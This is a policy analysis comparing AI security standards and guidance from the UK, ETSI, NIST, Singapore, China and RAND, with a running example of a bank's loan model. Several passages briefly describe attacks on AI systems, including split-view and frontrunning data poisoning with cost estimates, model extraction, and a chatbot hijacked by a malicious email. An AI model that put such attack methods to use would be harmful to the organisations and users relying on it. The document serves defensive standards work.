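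A deeper problem is that the formula gives the share of the researchers' own concerns that they rated as high-risk, while *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* presents the result as the share of high-risk problems that a framework leaves unaddressed. If the researchers had found another 50 trivial concerns in the ICO toolkit, its gap would have fallen to 24 percent without any improvement in the toolkit.

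Two further measures mostly reflect how the researchers sorted their concerns. One is each cause's share of the total risk score. These shares always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. The concerns about ALTAI had three causes, for an average of 0.33, while those about each of the other two documents had four, for an average of 0.25. The paper nevertheless treats the higher average as a sign that ALTAI has vaguer processes.

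The other measure is the "attack vector potential index". For each cause, the researchers multiplied its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, then added the results. The index mainly shows whether the concerns fall under one cause or several. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares gives exactly the published values of 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.29 for the AI RMF. A document with a single minor flaw would score 1, the maximum. The discussion section gives ALTAI a score of 4.23, which the formula can't produce.

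The individual observations are more useful than the scores. The researchers point out that the AI RMF playbook leaves terms such as "acceptable limits" undefined and doesn't make clear how to retire a supplier's model. They agreed closely on what counted as a concern (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But several concerns have little to do with attackers, such as one about the ICO's advice that information should be easy to understand. The incidents they cite include a fatal crash of an Uber test car and a dispute over exam grades in the UK, neither of which was an attack. The experts also saw only some of the concerns, and nobody checked for concerns the researchers had missed.

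### Why the frameworks avoid detailed rules

One objection to the study is that NIST left the details out on purpose. Dhiman describes the AI RMF as outcome-based rather than prescriptive, so that it stays usable as the technology changes. Requiring every model to keep 75 percent accuracy under attack would be too lax for one that controls a car's brakes and pointless for one that sorts holiday photos. A list of required defences written in January 2023 would also have missed much of what later made AI agents risky. The researchers partly agree, saying that the three documents don't fail at their original purposes and that the problem is organisations relying on them for security.

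This is a good defence of NIST, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether a supplier's system is secure. Two banks can both follow Measure 2.7 even if one spends a month attacking its own model and the other spends an afternoon. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that AI security standards have to settle which components need protection, what threatens them, and what counts as adequate protection in context. The frameworks and ISO/IEC 27090 cover components and threats fairly well, but they mostly let the organisation paying for the protection decide what is adequate.

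A framework can stay flexible and still be stricter about this by requiring the organisation to write down its threshold before testing, explain it, and show the result to someone who doesn't report to the project's manager. The bank might decide that no allowed change to an application may flip more than a tenth of the model's correct answers, while another firm might choose a different limit.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to take the assessor's judgement out of the final step of a risk assessment. They object that guidance such as the AI RMF has no fixed way of turning evidence into a result, so two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same files. In their method, an assessor inspects evidence such as lists of software packages and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then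 convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each ATLAS technique is.

The researchers tried the method on five open-source AI projects. When they raised a set of control scores to the maximum, the overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example. The rating for the worst technique didn't change, because it depended on controls outside that set. They had also proved that better control scores can never raise a feasibility rating, so the direction of the change was built into the method. People still have to write the scoring rules and decide which controls count against which technique. The method could make assessments easier to repeat and compare, but nobody attacked the projects before and after to see whether they had become harder to break into.

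## From government guidelines to a European Standard for AI security

While ISO and NIST wrote frameworks for whole organisations, the British government developed a list of requirements for AI systems. The list began as advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and became a European Standard in December 2025. Every version is voluntary, though the later ones use firmer wording and some of their content is vaguer.

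### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) is guidance for anyone who builds or runs a system with a machine-learning component. It examines each step of a typical machine-learning project for places to attack. For each principle, it explains why the principle matters, sets goals and suggests ways to reach them. It is not intended as a checklist or a framework for grading a system. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because developers build such models differently.

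One of the NCSC's principles is to limit what attackers can learn. A company that announces which free model its product is built on makes attacks easier, because attackers can practise on that model and then use the same methods on the product. Another principle is to dispose of a trained model as carefully as its training data, because the model can reveal information about that data.

In November 2023, the NCSC and its American counterpart CISA, together with agencies from 16 other countries, issued the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors. The guidelines have four areas:

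- **Secure design** covers staff awareness, threat modelling and the choice of model.
- **Secure development** covers suppliers, the protection of assets, documentation, and shortcuts that the team will have to fix later.
- **Secure deployment** covers infrastructure, protection of the model, incident plans, and testing before release.
- **Secure operation and maintenance** covers monitoring, updates and sharing lessons with others.

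The guidelines are also voluntary, and most of them describe what a well-run team does ("you apply", "you document"). They place responsibility on the provider of an AI component, since customers can rarely see enough of it to judge the risks.

The 2023 guidelines barely cover disposal, mentioning decommissioning only in a passage on technical debt. The NCSC later revised the 2022 document as *Machine learning principles*, which DataGuidance's *UK* dates to 22 May 2024. The revision kept a separate part on disposal but otherwise adopted the guidelines' life-cycle areas.

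### Risks at each stage of the life cycle

A March 2024 study from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology examined where risks arise across four phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment and maintenance. The researchers identified 100 relevant publications, of which 72 were risk assessments and 28 were documents from governments and industry bodies. For each phase, they listed the vulnerabilities and described how an attacker could exploit each one and with what effect. They also included 23 case studies, some of real attacks and others of demonstrations.

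They concluded that the existing literature contained no single comprehensive assessment of AI-specific risks at every stage, although 71 of the 100 publications covered several phases or took a broader view. The researchers searched only in English and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work. Their four phases did not include the end of a system's life, which the NCSC had covered in 2022.

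The study also drew on interviews with five insurance, banking and media clients of its co-author, Grant Thornton. Some didn't know that their organisation used AI or what risks came with it. The others knew about the risks but had nobody who could assess them. This is a tiny sample of one firm's clients, but the results resemble those of earlier, larger interview studies.

### The Code of Practice

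In May 2024, the UK government published a draft code with 12 principles and asked for comments until August. Its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80 percent supported the plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into an international standard, and 11 percent opposed it. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements at once.

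The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) followed on 31 January 2025. The government added a thirteenth principle, on end of life, after the consultation. It also replaced the term "data controller" with "data custodian", because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law.

Some respondents had asked for more detail. The government did not want the Code to be prescriptive, so it left the detail out and hired the software company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide. Other respondents had warned that there might not be enough skilled people to carry out the Code, a problem that a guide can only partly solve. The consultation shows that the plan was popular among people who chose to respond, but it provides no evidence that following the Code prevents attacks.

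### Firmer verbs, sometimes with less content

Seven of the Code's 13 principles have nearly the same titles as sections of the 2023 guidelines. The Code differs from the guidelines in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The Code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must meet every applicable requirement.

For some measures, the Code clearly improved on the guidelines. The guidelines describe a team that applies "appropriate controls" against attacks through its API. Under the Code, a developer that offers an API to outsiders "shall" apply such controls, for example by limiting the rate of queries. A customer can ask whether there is a limit and test it.

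By contrast, the wording on testing became weaker. The guidelines call for "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming" before release. The Code now requires developers to ensure that what they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process", but it omits red teaming and the word "effective". A developer could meet this requirement with a much weaker test than the guidelines describe.

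### From the Code to EN 304 223

The government took the Code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast, as it was in this case. According to the version history in the standard itself, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2025), ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards bodies then reviewed and voted on the proposed European Standard between September and December. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 V2.1.1 on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

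A European Standard has more standing than a technical specification because national standards bodies must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, in this case by 30 September 2026. Their adoption of the standard does not oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian standards body's record, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard.

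ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle. The standard is formally European, so "global" describes ETSI's ambition, although anyone may adopt it. ISO/IEC 27090 came out ten months after EN 304 223 was adopted and provides only guidance.

The provisions on design and development are almost word for word those of the Code, and ETSI's editing was not always careful. The definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect, an oddity copied from the Code. ETSI also added a reference to provisions on open source, but it points to a clause on infrastructure that has none. These slips do little harm by themselves, but some will be awkward for an assessor who needs the exact meaning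 of a provision.

### The 13 principles

ETSI distinguishes three main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys it or keeps it running. A data custodian controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. One organisation can have several roles, so a bank that builds and runs its own loan model is both developer and operator.

The table gives one example of a requirement and one of a recommendation for each principle.

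| Phase and principle | Primarily for | Example of a "shall" | Example of a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design:** 1. Raise awareness | Developers, operators, custodians | Include AI in security training | Send updates through several channels |
| 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | Give the system only the permissions it needs | Encourage staff to report risks |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | Analyse threats to the system | Check that outside parties can handle the risks assigned to them |
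| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | Support human oversight with technical measures, if it serves as a safeguard | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
| **Development:** 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | Keep an inventory of assets | Be able to restore a known good state |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | Separate development environments from others | Make sure that cloud contracts support the requirements |
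| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model | None |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | Publish fingerprints of model files for those who receive them | Log changes to the system prompt |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent security testers |
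| **Deployment:** 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Not stated; mostly operators | Tell end-users how the system uses their data | Help them during and after an incident |
| **Maintenance:** 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | Supply security updates where possible | Test a major update like a new model |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for signs of attack |
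| **End of life:** 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | Securely delete data when retiring a system | None |

The standard has 72 numbered provisions. Forty-nine contain at least one requirement ("shall"), and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should"). All six provisions on the supply chain contain a requirement, compared with only two of the six on testing, one of the four on monitoring and one of the five on human responsibility.

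ETSI is strictest about inventories, permissions and documentation, and more lenient about finding out whether attacks succeed. An operator has to log what users do but is only advised to read the logs. This may be because a small firm can draw up an inventory by itself, while testing a model well requires skills that many firms lack.

### Threat modelling in detail

If a software firm develops a loan model and a bank operates it, both shall analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks under principle 3. Under the same provision, threat modelling "should" include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks, such as poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

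On its own, the "shall" requirement would allow an analysis that considers only stolen passwords. Principle 2 partly closes this gap by also requiring developers and operators to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, which they can't sensibly do without considering those attacks.

The firm and the bank shall repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting. For example, if the bank starts to accept photographs of payslips, it has to consider doctored images. The firm shall also manage the risk of functions that nobody needs, such as image processing in a model that the bank only gives text. The bank then chooses controls based on the risks, their cost and its own risk tolerance.

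If the firm finds threats that it can't resolve, it must tell the bank, and the bank must tell its end-users. The provision recommends including detailed descriptions of the risks. This information helps the bank's loan officers, who can look more closely at doubtful applications. But the definition of end-users includes consumers who use an AI system, which arguably covers people who apply through the bank's website. Read literally, the provision would require the bank to warn dishonest applicants about its model's weaknesses.

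This conflicts with the NCSC's principle of limiting what attackers can learn, which has no direct counterpart among the 13 principles. The nearest provision recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct its non-public parts. A sensible bank would have to work out for itself that it should give its staff the details and its customers a general warning.

### Protecting and documenting data and models

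Principles 5 and 8 cover the software firm's assets and what it can prove about them. The firm shall list its assets, track versions, protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and check and clean data and inputs. If the weights could be confidential, it shall give them "proportionate" protection. It shall also repeat the data checks when it revises the model in response to user feedback, since fraudsters could get their own records into the training data at that point.

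When the firm delivers the model, it shall also supply cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The bank calculates the hash of the file it received and compares it with the one the firm published. If they differ, the file has changed since the firm calculated its hash. If they match, the bank knows it has the file the firm meant to send, but that file could still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

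For training data from public sources, the standard requires the firm to document where the data came from and how it was obtained and used. The record should include the web address and the date and time of collection. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Suppose researchers report that a website carried poisoned pages for two weeks in March. A firm with these records can check whether it collected those pages during that period. Without the dates, it would know only that it had used the site at some point, and it might retrain the model unnecessarily.

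The requirement to name the source applies only to public data. The corrupt employee in the bank's case works for a private supplier, and for purchased data naming the source is only recommended. The firm must still check the data, but false records that look plausible could pass, as they could in CRISP-DM's quality review.

### Disposal in detail

Principle 13 has two provisions, both requirements. A developer or operator that retires a model or system shall involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". A developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model shall also involve the custodians and securely dispose of the assets.

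If the bank retires its loan model, the custodians can tell it where copies of the customer data are and which ones the law requires it to keep. The bank then deletes the rest. The provision doesn't mention the model's weights, although a careful reader would count them as data. Like CRISP-DM, it doesn't mention shutting down the query interface.

ETSI's provision on transfers is hard to follow. A firm that sells a model can't destroy the copy it is selling, so ETSI presumably means that the seller should delete its remaining copies. But that reading doesn't work if two firms share ownership, because both need a copy.

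The NCSC gave better advice in 2022 on what to keep after retiring a model. It said that an organisation may need to defend its decisions long afterwards, and should consider whether the logs, weights or training data would allow it to do so. For example, a rejected applicant might sue a bank two years later, and if the bank had deleted everything, it could not show how the model had reached its decision. The word "applicable" in the standard allows organisations to keep such material, but the standard does not advise them on what to keep.

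### What the implementation guide adds

ETSI's companion report, TR 104 128, grew out of the guide that Kainos wrote for the British government. According to ETSI, it applies the provisions to examples such as a company's customer service chatbot, a hospital chatbot that gives health advice, a fraud detection system from a medium-sized software company, and a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential case files.

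The examples matter because the same provision can require very different work for different systems. "Proportionate" protection of training data requires much more for the law firm's case files than for a collection of public product descriptions. A small firm without security staff can start from the example closest to its own system.

TR 104 128 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ETSI lists it among documents that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". If a customer and a supplier disagree about whether a measure is good enough, either can cite the guide in support, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. In January 2026, ETSI announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

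### How much is enough?

The ETSI standard requires testing before release but doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what result should stop a release. Even the hypothetical loan model that was only 35 percent accurate under attack could therefore meet the requirement, as it could NIST's Measure 2.7.

No model could literally meet the seemingly stricter requirement to "withstand" adversarial attacks, since the NCSC writes that complete security against attackers will never be possible. ETSI also acknowledges that some risk will remain after an organisation has applied controls. An assessor would therefore have to read "withstand" as "withstand reasonably well" and decide what is reasonable for a loan model. Another ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

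Despite these gaps, a customer can use the standard to check whether a supplier has an inventory, published hashes, a limit on queries and a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A supplier that lacks all four is probably neglecting the harder work too. For the other requirements, the customer would be wise to write its own threshold into the contract and to make independent testing, which ETSI only recommends, a condition of purchase.

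The standard's references also show how quickly such a document becomes outdated. In December 2025, ETSI still cited the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which NIST had replaced in March of that year.

### Systems outside the scope

ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems purely for research. This exemption applies only to systems that are never put into use, so a university could no longer rely on it after letting its hospital try out a research model.

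The scope is otherwise broad. It includes generative AI and other deep neural networks, and the definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover a simple loan model. Some provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models, which makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a model and can't know who runs it, but the standard doesn't specify which ones.

The UK government also judged that companies that sell models without developing or deploying them were probably outside the Code and covered by its software and governance codes. A reseller could therefore pass on a tampered model without breaking the Code, and the buyer would have to catch the problem through its own checks on suppliers.

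### Singapore and China

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore co-signed the 2023 guidelines and published its own *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. These voluntary guidelines are mainly for owners of AI systems and follow the life cycle from planning and design through development, deployment and operation to end of life, when they call for secure disposal of data and models. They included this last stage three months before the British Code did. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists Singapore's guidelines among its references, and ETSI has since mapped its requirements to them.

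Singapore's guidelines are close in content to EN 304 223, but Singapore asks the system owner to begin with a risk assessment and then choose suitable measures, with suggestions in a companion guide. ETSI has a fixed set of requirements, some of which apply whatever the assessment finds. Singapore's approach is easier for a small firm with a low-risk system, but it gives a customer less to check, because two firms can follow the guidelines and adopt quite different measures.

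China did not sign the 2023 guidelines. Its main national standard in this area, GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Companion standards cover training data and its labelling. The standard is formally voluntary, since "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. But under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must register with the authorities and undergo a security assessment, which gives them good reason to follow the standard.

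Some of the requirements would be familiar to a European developer. The national standard builds on TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from February 2024 that requires providers to record where training data came from, separate the training environment from the one in which the model answers users, and monitor inputs for attacks.

TC260-003 also sets numerical thresholds, which ETSI avoids. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. The provider also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. A regulator can check these figures, and a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve.

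Most of the numbers, however, concern the content of the model's output. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the listed risks include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A chatbot could score well above 90 percent on these questions and still forward its owner's messages to a stranger after reading a malicious email. A European developer that met every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 could fail the Chinese test, because the ETSI standard has no requirements on political content.

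## How US agencies adapt general security controls to AI

The United States has not written a separate AI security standard comparable to EN 304 223. American agencies have mostly extended the cybersecurity documents they already had. NIST has four main extensions of this kind, and by early December 2026 it had finished only one of them:

| General document | What it contains | Extension for AI | Status in early December 2026 |
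|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) | Practices for writing secure software | SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Outcomes that a security programme should achieve | Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security and privacy controls | Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Outline for discussion, January 2026 |
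| Guidance on high-performance computing | Threats and controls for very large computers | SP 800-239, on AI data centres | Public draft, July 2026 |

None of the four is mandatory for private companies, but SP 800-53 itself is mandatory for federal agencies. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, contractors must also implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Many organisations therefore already have staff who know its controls and auditors who check them.

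NIST also notes that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the infrastructure it runs on. But in its August 2025 concept paper for the overlays, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST acknowledged that AI systems face distinct risks to model integrity and training data security.

### Developing generative models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds practices, tasks and recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software development. NIST published the final version, SP 800-218A, on 26 July 2024.

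Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI* lists model producers, system producers and acquirers as the guidance's three audiences. If a bank builds an email assistant on another company's language model, that company is the model producer and the bank is the system producer. If the bank instead buys a finished assistant, it is an acquirer and can use the guidance to decide what to ask the seller.

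NIST's general framework for secure software development, SP 800-218, mainly covers code. SP 800-218A extends its protections to training data and model weights, and adds a practice of checking data for signs of poisoning before training, which a developer following only the general framework could miss.

The document formally covers generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could also be used to cause harm. The bank's loan model is neither, although most of the advice would suit it. The document focuses on developing models and leaves running them to other guidance.

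### Protecting the data

In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued an information sheet, *AI Data Security*. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The sheet contains ten general practices, from encryption to secure deletion, and more detailed advice on data supply chains, poisoned data and data drift (gradual change in the data a model receives). For a dataset from outside, the main steps are:

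1. Before storing the dataset, the team checks it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material and signs it digitally.
2. The team keeps the data in a ledger that people can add to but not overwrite. Anyone who changes a record stores the result as a new entry and signs it.
3. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database.

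CRISP-DM has no equivalent of the third step. The ledger also makes it harder for an insider at the bank to alter loan records unnoticed, because he would have to sign the change and the original would remain. Like other provenance records, it can't reveal that someone at the supplier falsified the data beforehand. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised data, but a supplier deceived by its own employee could honestly sign that certification.

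Many large datasets are lists of links to images or text on other people's websites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, which is called split-view poisoning. NSA and its partners report that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost $60. They recommend that the dataset's curator publish a hash of each item and that users discard any download that doesn't match.

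In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the false text is saved before volunteers can remove it. Industry researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The site can make this harder by saving pages in random order, or by holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them. Both measures depend on reviewers noticing the malicious edit.

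When a company collects data through its own web crawl, the data has no curator and no original version to check it against. A developer can reject any pairing of a picture and caption that doesn't appear on many different sites. The agencies advise organisations without the resources for proper checks not to use such data for now. They call filtering by the developers of large models "a best-effort endeavor".

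Their advice on telling poisoning from drift is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably indicate drift and abrupt ones an attack. But an attack by a fraudster who submits a few slightly unusual loan applications each day would look like drift.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework divides security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers setting an organisation's strategy and responsibilities, and Identify covers finding out what it owns and what threatens it. The functions contain 106 subcategories, each describing an outcome to achieve. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through all of them and note what AI changes.

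They consider each subcategory from three angles, called focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems.
- **Defend** is about using AI to improve the organisation's defences.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI.

Each focus area has its own priority for the subcategory: 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Foundational outcomes still matter but are less urgent. Where AI requires nothing new, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

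Subcategory PR.AA-05, under Protect, shows how this works. Its outcome is that the organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions, and gives each user or system no more access than it needs. The general advice is to give AI systems their own permissions and policies, separate from those for other users and systems on the network. The rest of the entry, in summary, is:

| Focus area | Priority | Advice |
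|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Consider new policies on permissions, because AI systems can interact in unpredictable ways |
| Defend | 2 | Use AI to flag unusual logins, and regularly review the privileges of defensive AI agents |
| Thwart | 1 | Apply standard practices strictly, because attackers can use AI to obtain passwords and keys |

The bank could reuse the list of the email assistant's permissions that it would draw up under the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, and set a date to review it. The entry also refers to related controls in SP 800-53, including AC-06 on least privilege, so staff can find specific safeguards for the outcome.

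Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting the priorities is subjective. Some of their choices are questionable. Under Secure, general staff training gets a 1, while learning from security tests and handling vulnerability reports each get a 3, and the draft advises only standard practices for them. Yet Megas and colleagues warn in the introduction that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data and hard to fix. A company that receives a report of a successful prompt injection may have no patch to issue, in which case its usual procedure will not be enough.

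The entry on stored data has a similar weakness. It lists poisoning as a concern but recommends the same encryption and backups as for other software, which do not protect against records that were poisoned before they were stored.

NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" after adopting the term "SI" that autumn. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. Relying on it that way would be risky while NIST warns that it may change the text significantly.

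### Control overlays for SP 800-53

The overlays are meant to be more concrete than the profile. NIST plans them for five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, along with the method for the series. An introductory volume, IR 8605, will explain the method, and volumes A to D will contain the overlays, with both agent cases in volume D. The predictive overlay has two example uses, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

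Federal agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact by how much harm a breach would do, and NIST sets a minimum set of controls, or baseline, for each level. NIST's AI overlays assume that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate and already implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlays short, since they cover only what AI changes, but makes them harder for a small firm to use, because it would first need to implement hundreds of general controls. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

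To build each overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy with SP 800-53 controls that could counter them, identifies which of those controls are already in the moderate baseline, and then tailors the controls. Tailoring can mean changing a control's requirement, filling in a value it leaves open, or adding an explanation.

The outline contains 11 sample controls, five of them in the moderate baseline. For four attacks that matter to the bank's loan model, the samples match up as follows:

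| Attack | Identifier | Sample controls in the baseline | Sample controls outside the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Impact analyses (CM-04) | Threat modelling (SA-11(02)), quality metrics (SA-15(01)), reuse of threat information (SA-15(08)) |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Baseline configuration (CM-02), vulnerability scanning (RA-05) | None |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Automated monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Detection of denial-of-service attacks (SC-05(03)), prevention of exfiltration (SC-07(10)) |
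| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | None | Prevention of exfiltration (SC-07(10)) |

An organisation that had implemented only the baseline would therefore lack most of the sample controls against evasion. The sample controls offer little protection against poisoning, because neither a record of the system's configuration nor a vulnerability scan examines the training data. NIST proposes 48 further controls, including provenance and input checks, penetration testing and differential privacy, but has not yet tailored them.

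The matching is also incomplete. The entry on automated monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion but lists only the identifier for model extraction. The entry on least privilege lists only one of the taxonomy's three identifiers for model poisoning, the one for attacks on availability.

### Two tailored controls

The general version of AC-06 limits people and programs to the access they need. The outline extends this to models and the pipelines that train them. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, service that runs models, and monitoring agent its own unshared identity, and restricting each to specific data, model files and computing resources.

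At the bank, the training pipeline could read the loan records and write a new model. The public service that assesses applications could read the finished model but not the training data, and the monitoring program could read only the logs. An attacker who took over the public service could not then poison the next version of the model. An auditor can easily verify this by checking whether the service's account can write to the training data.

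SA-15(01) covers quality metrics, which developers define in advance and then show they have met. The outline suggests that these metrics can include resilience to known types of attack, and that organisations are not expected to deploy models that miss their targets. If the bank required 75 percent accuracy under attack, it would not deploy the hypothetical model that managed only 35 percent. This is closer to a pass mark than anything in EN 304 223 or the AI Risk Management Framework.

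However, the bank chooses the target and could set it at 30 percent. The advice is also in the control's "discussion", which in SP 800-53 explains a control and adds no requirements. NIST did not change the requirement itself in any of the 11 samples. Its additions are all explanation except for one open value it filled in, for how often to scan for vulnerabilities (at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk).

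### A timetable that slipped

NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for IR 8605 and the predictive AI volume to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. On 2 December 2026, the newest draft on the project page was still the January outline.

NIST planned to release drafts of the remaining volumes during 2026 and 2027 and, if resources allowed, final versions of the whole series in 2027. The volume on agents is planned last, although agents can do more damage than a model that only makes predictions. NIST may have to revise how it matches attacks to controls, because the outline uses the 2025 taxonomy and a successor, SP 2400-102, is now in draft.

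### Data centres and stolen weights

The overlays largely do not cover the computers that AI systems run on. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines those computers. NIST published it as draft SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and is accepting comments until 25 September. It builds on earlier work on high-performance computing, including *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

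The draft describes a typical AI data centre and analyses where existing security falls short. According to Mondaq's summary, the threats include malicious insiders, customers who share the same machines, tampered firmware, and interception of traffic when several data centres train one model together. They also include model extraction through automated queries, which the draft calls distillation. The recommended safeguards include closely monitoring the gateway that receives queries, using hardware that protects data during computation, and requiring human approval before a model goes into production. The draft does not cover buildings, power, cooling or personnel.

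Data centres also show why agencies can't always copy general controls unchanged. Traditional network security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a site. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that training moves an extremely high volume of traffic between machines inside the site. A firewall at the edge can't inspect that traffic. The foundation still recommends adapting SP 800-53, provided that the adaptation is explicitly tailored to how training clusters work.

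For companies whose weights are worth stealing, the best-known yardstick comes from outside government. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
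|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber units in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND's security levels are a nonbinding research proposal. The recommended measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, and hardening the interfaces through which staff and customers use the model. At the time, RAND judged that reaching SL5 would take years of further work and government help.

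NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's levels depend on who is likely to attempt one, so the two can lead to different security requirements. A bank might rate its loan model as moderate impact and reasonably aim for SL2 or SL3, because few foreign intelligence services would want it. A developer of a leading general-purpose model would attract much more capable attackers, whom the moderate baseline was not designed to stop.

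### Can general controls handle learned behaviour?

Reusing existing security controls saves work. A bank can add its training pipeline to its existing access reviews, and its auditors already know what evidence to ask for. A federal buyer can put SP 800-53 controls into a contract without inventing new terms. SP 800-53 already contained controls for provenance and differential privacy, so NIST did not have to write everything from scratch.

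Reusing general controls has not been quick, though. By December 2026, nearly 16 months after the concept paper, NIST had not published a draft of any overlay. The British government and ETSI took about 19 months to turn a draft code into an adopted European Standard, although the standard has far less detail on individual controls.

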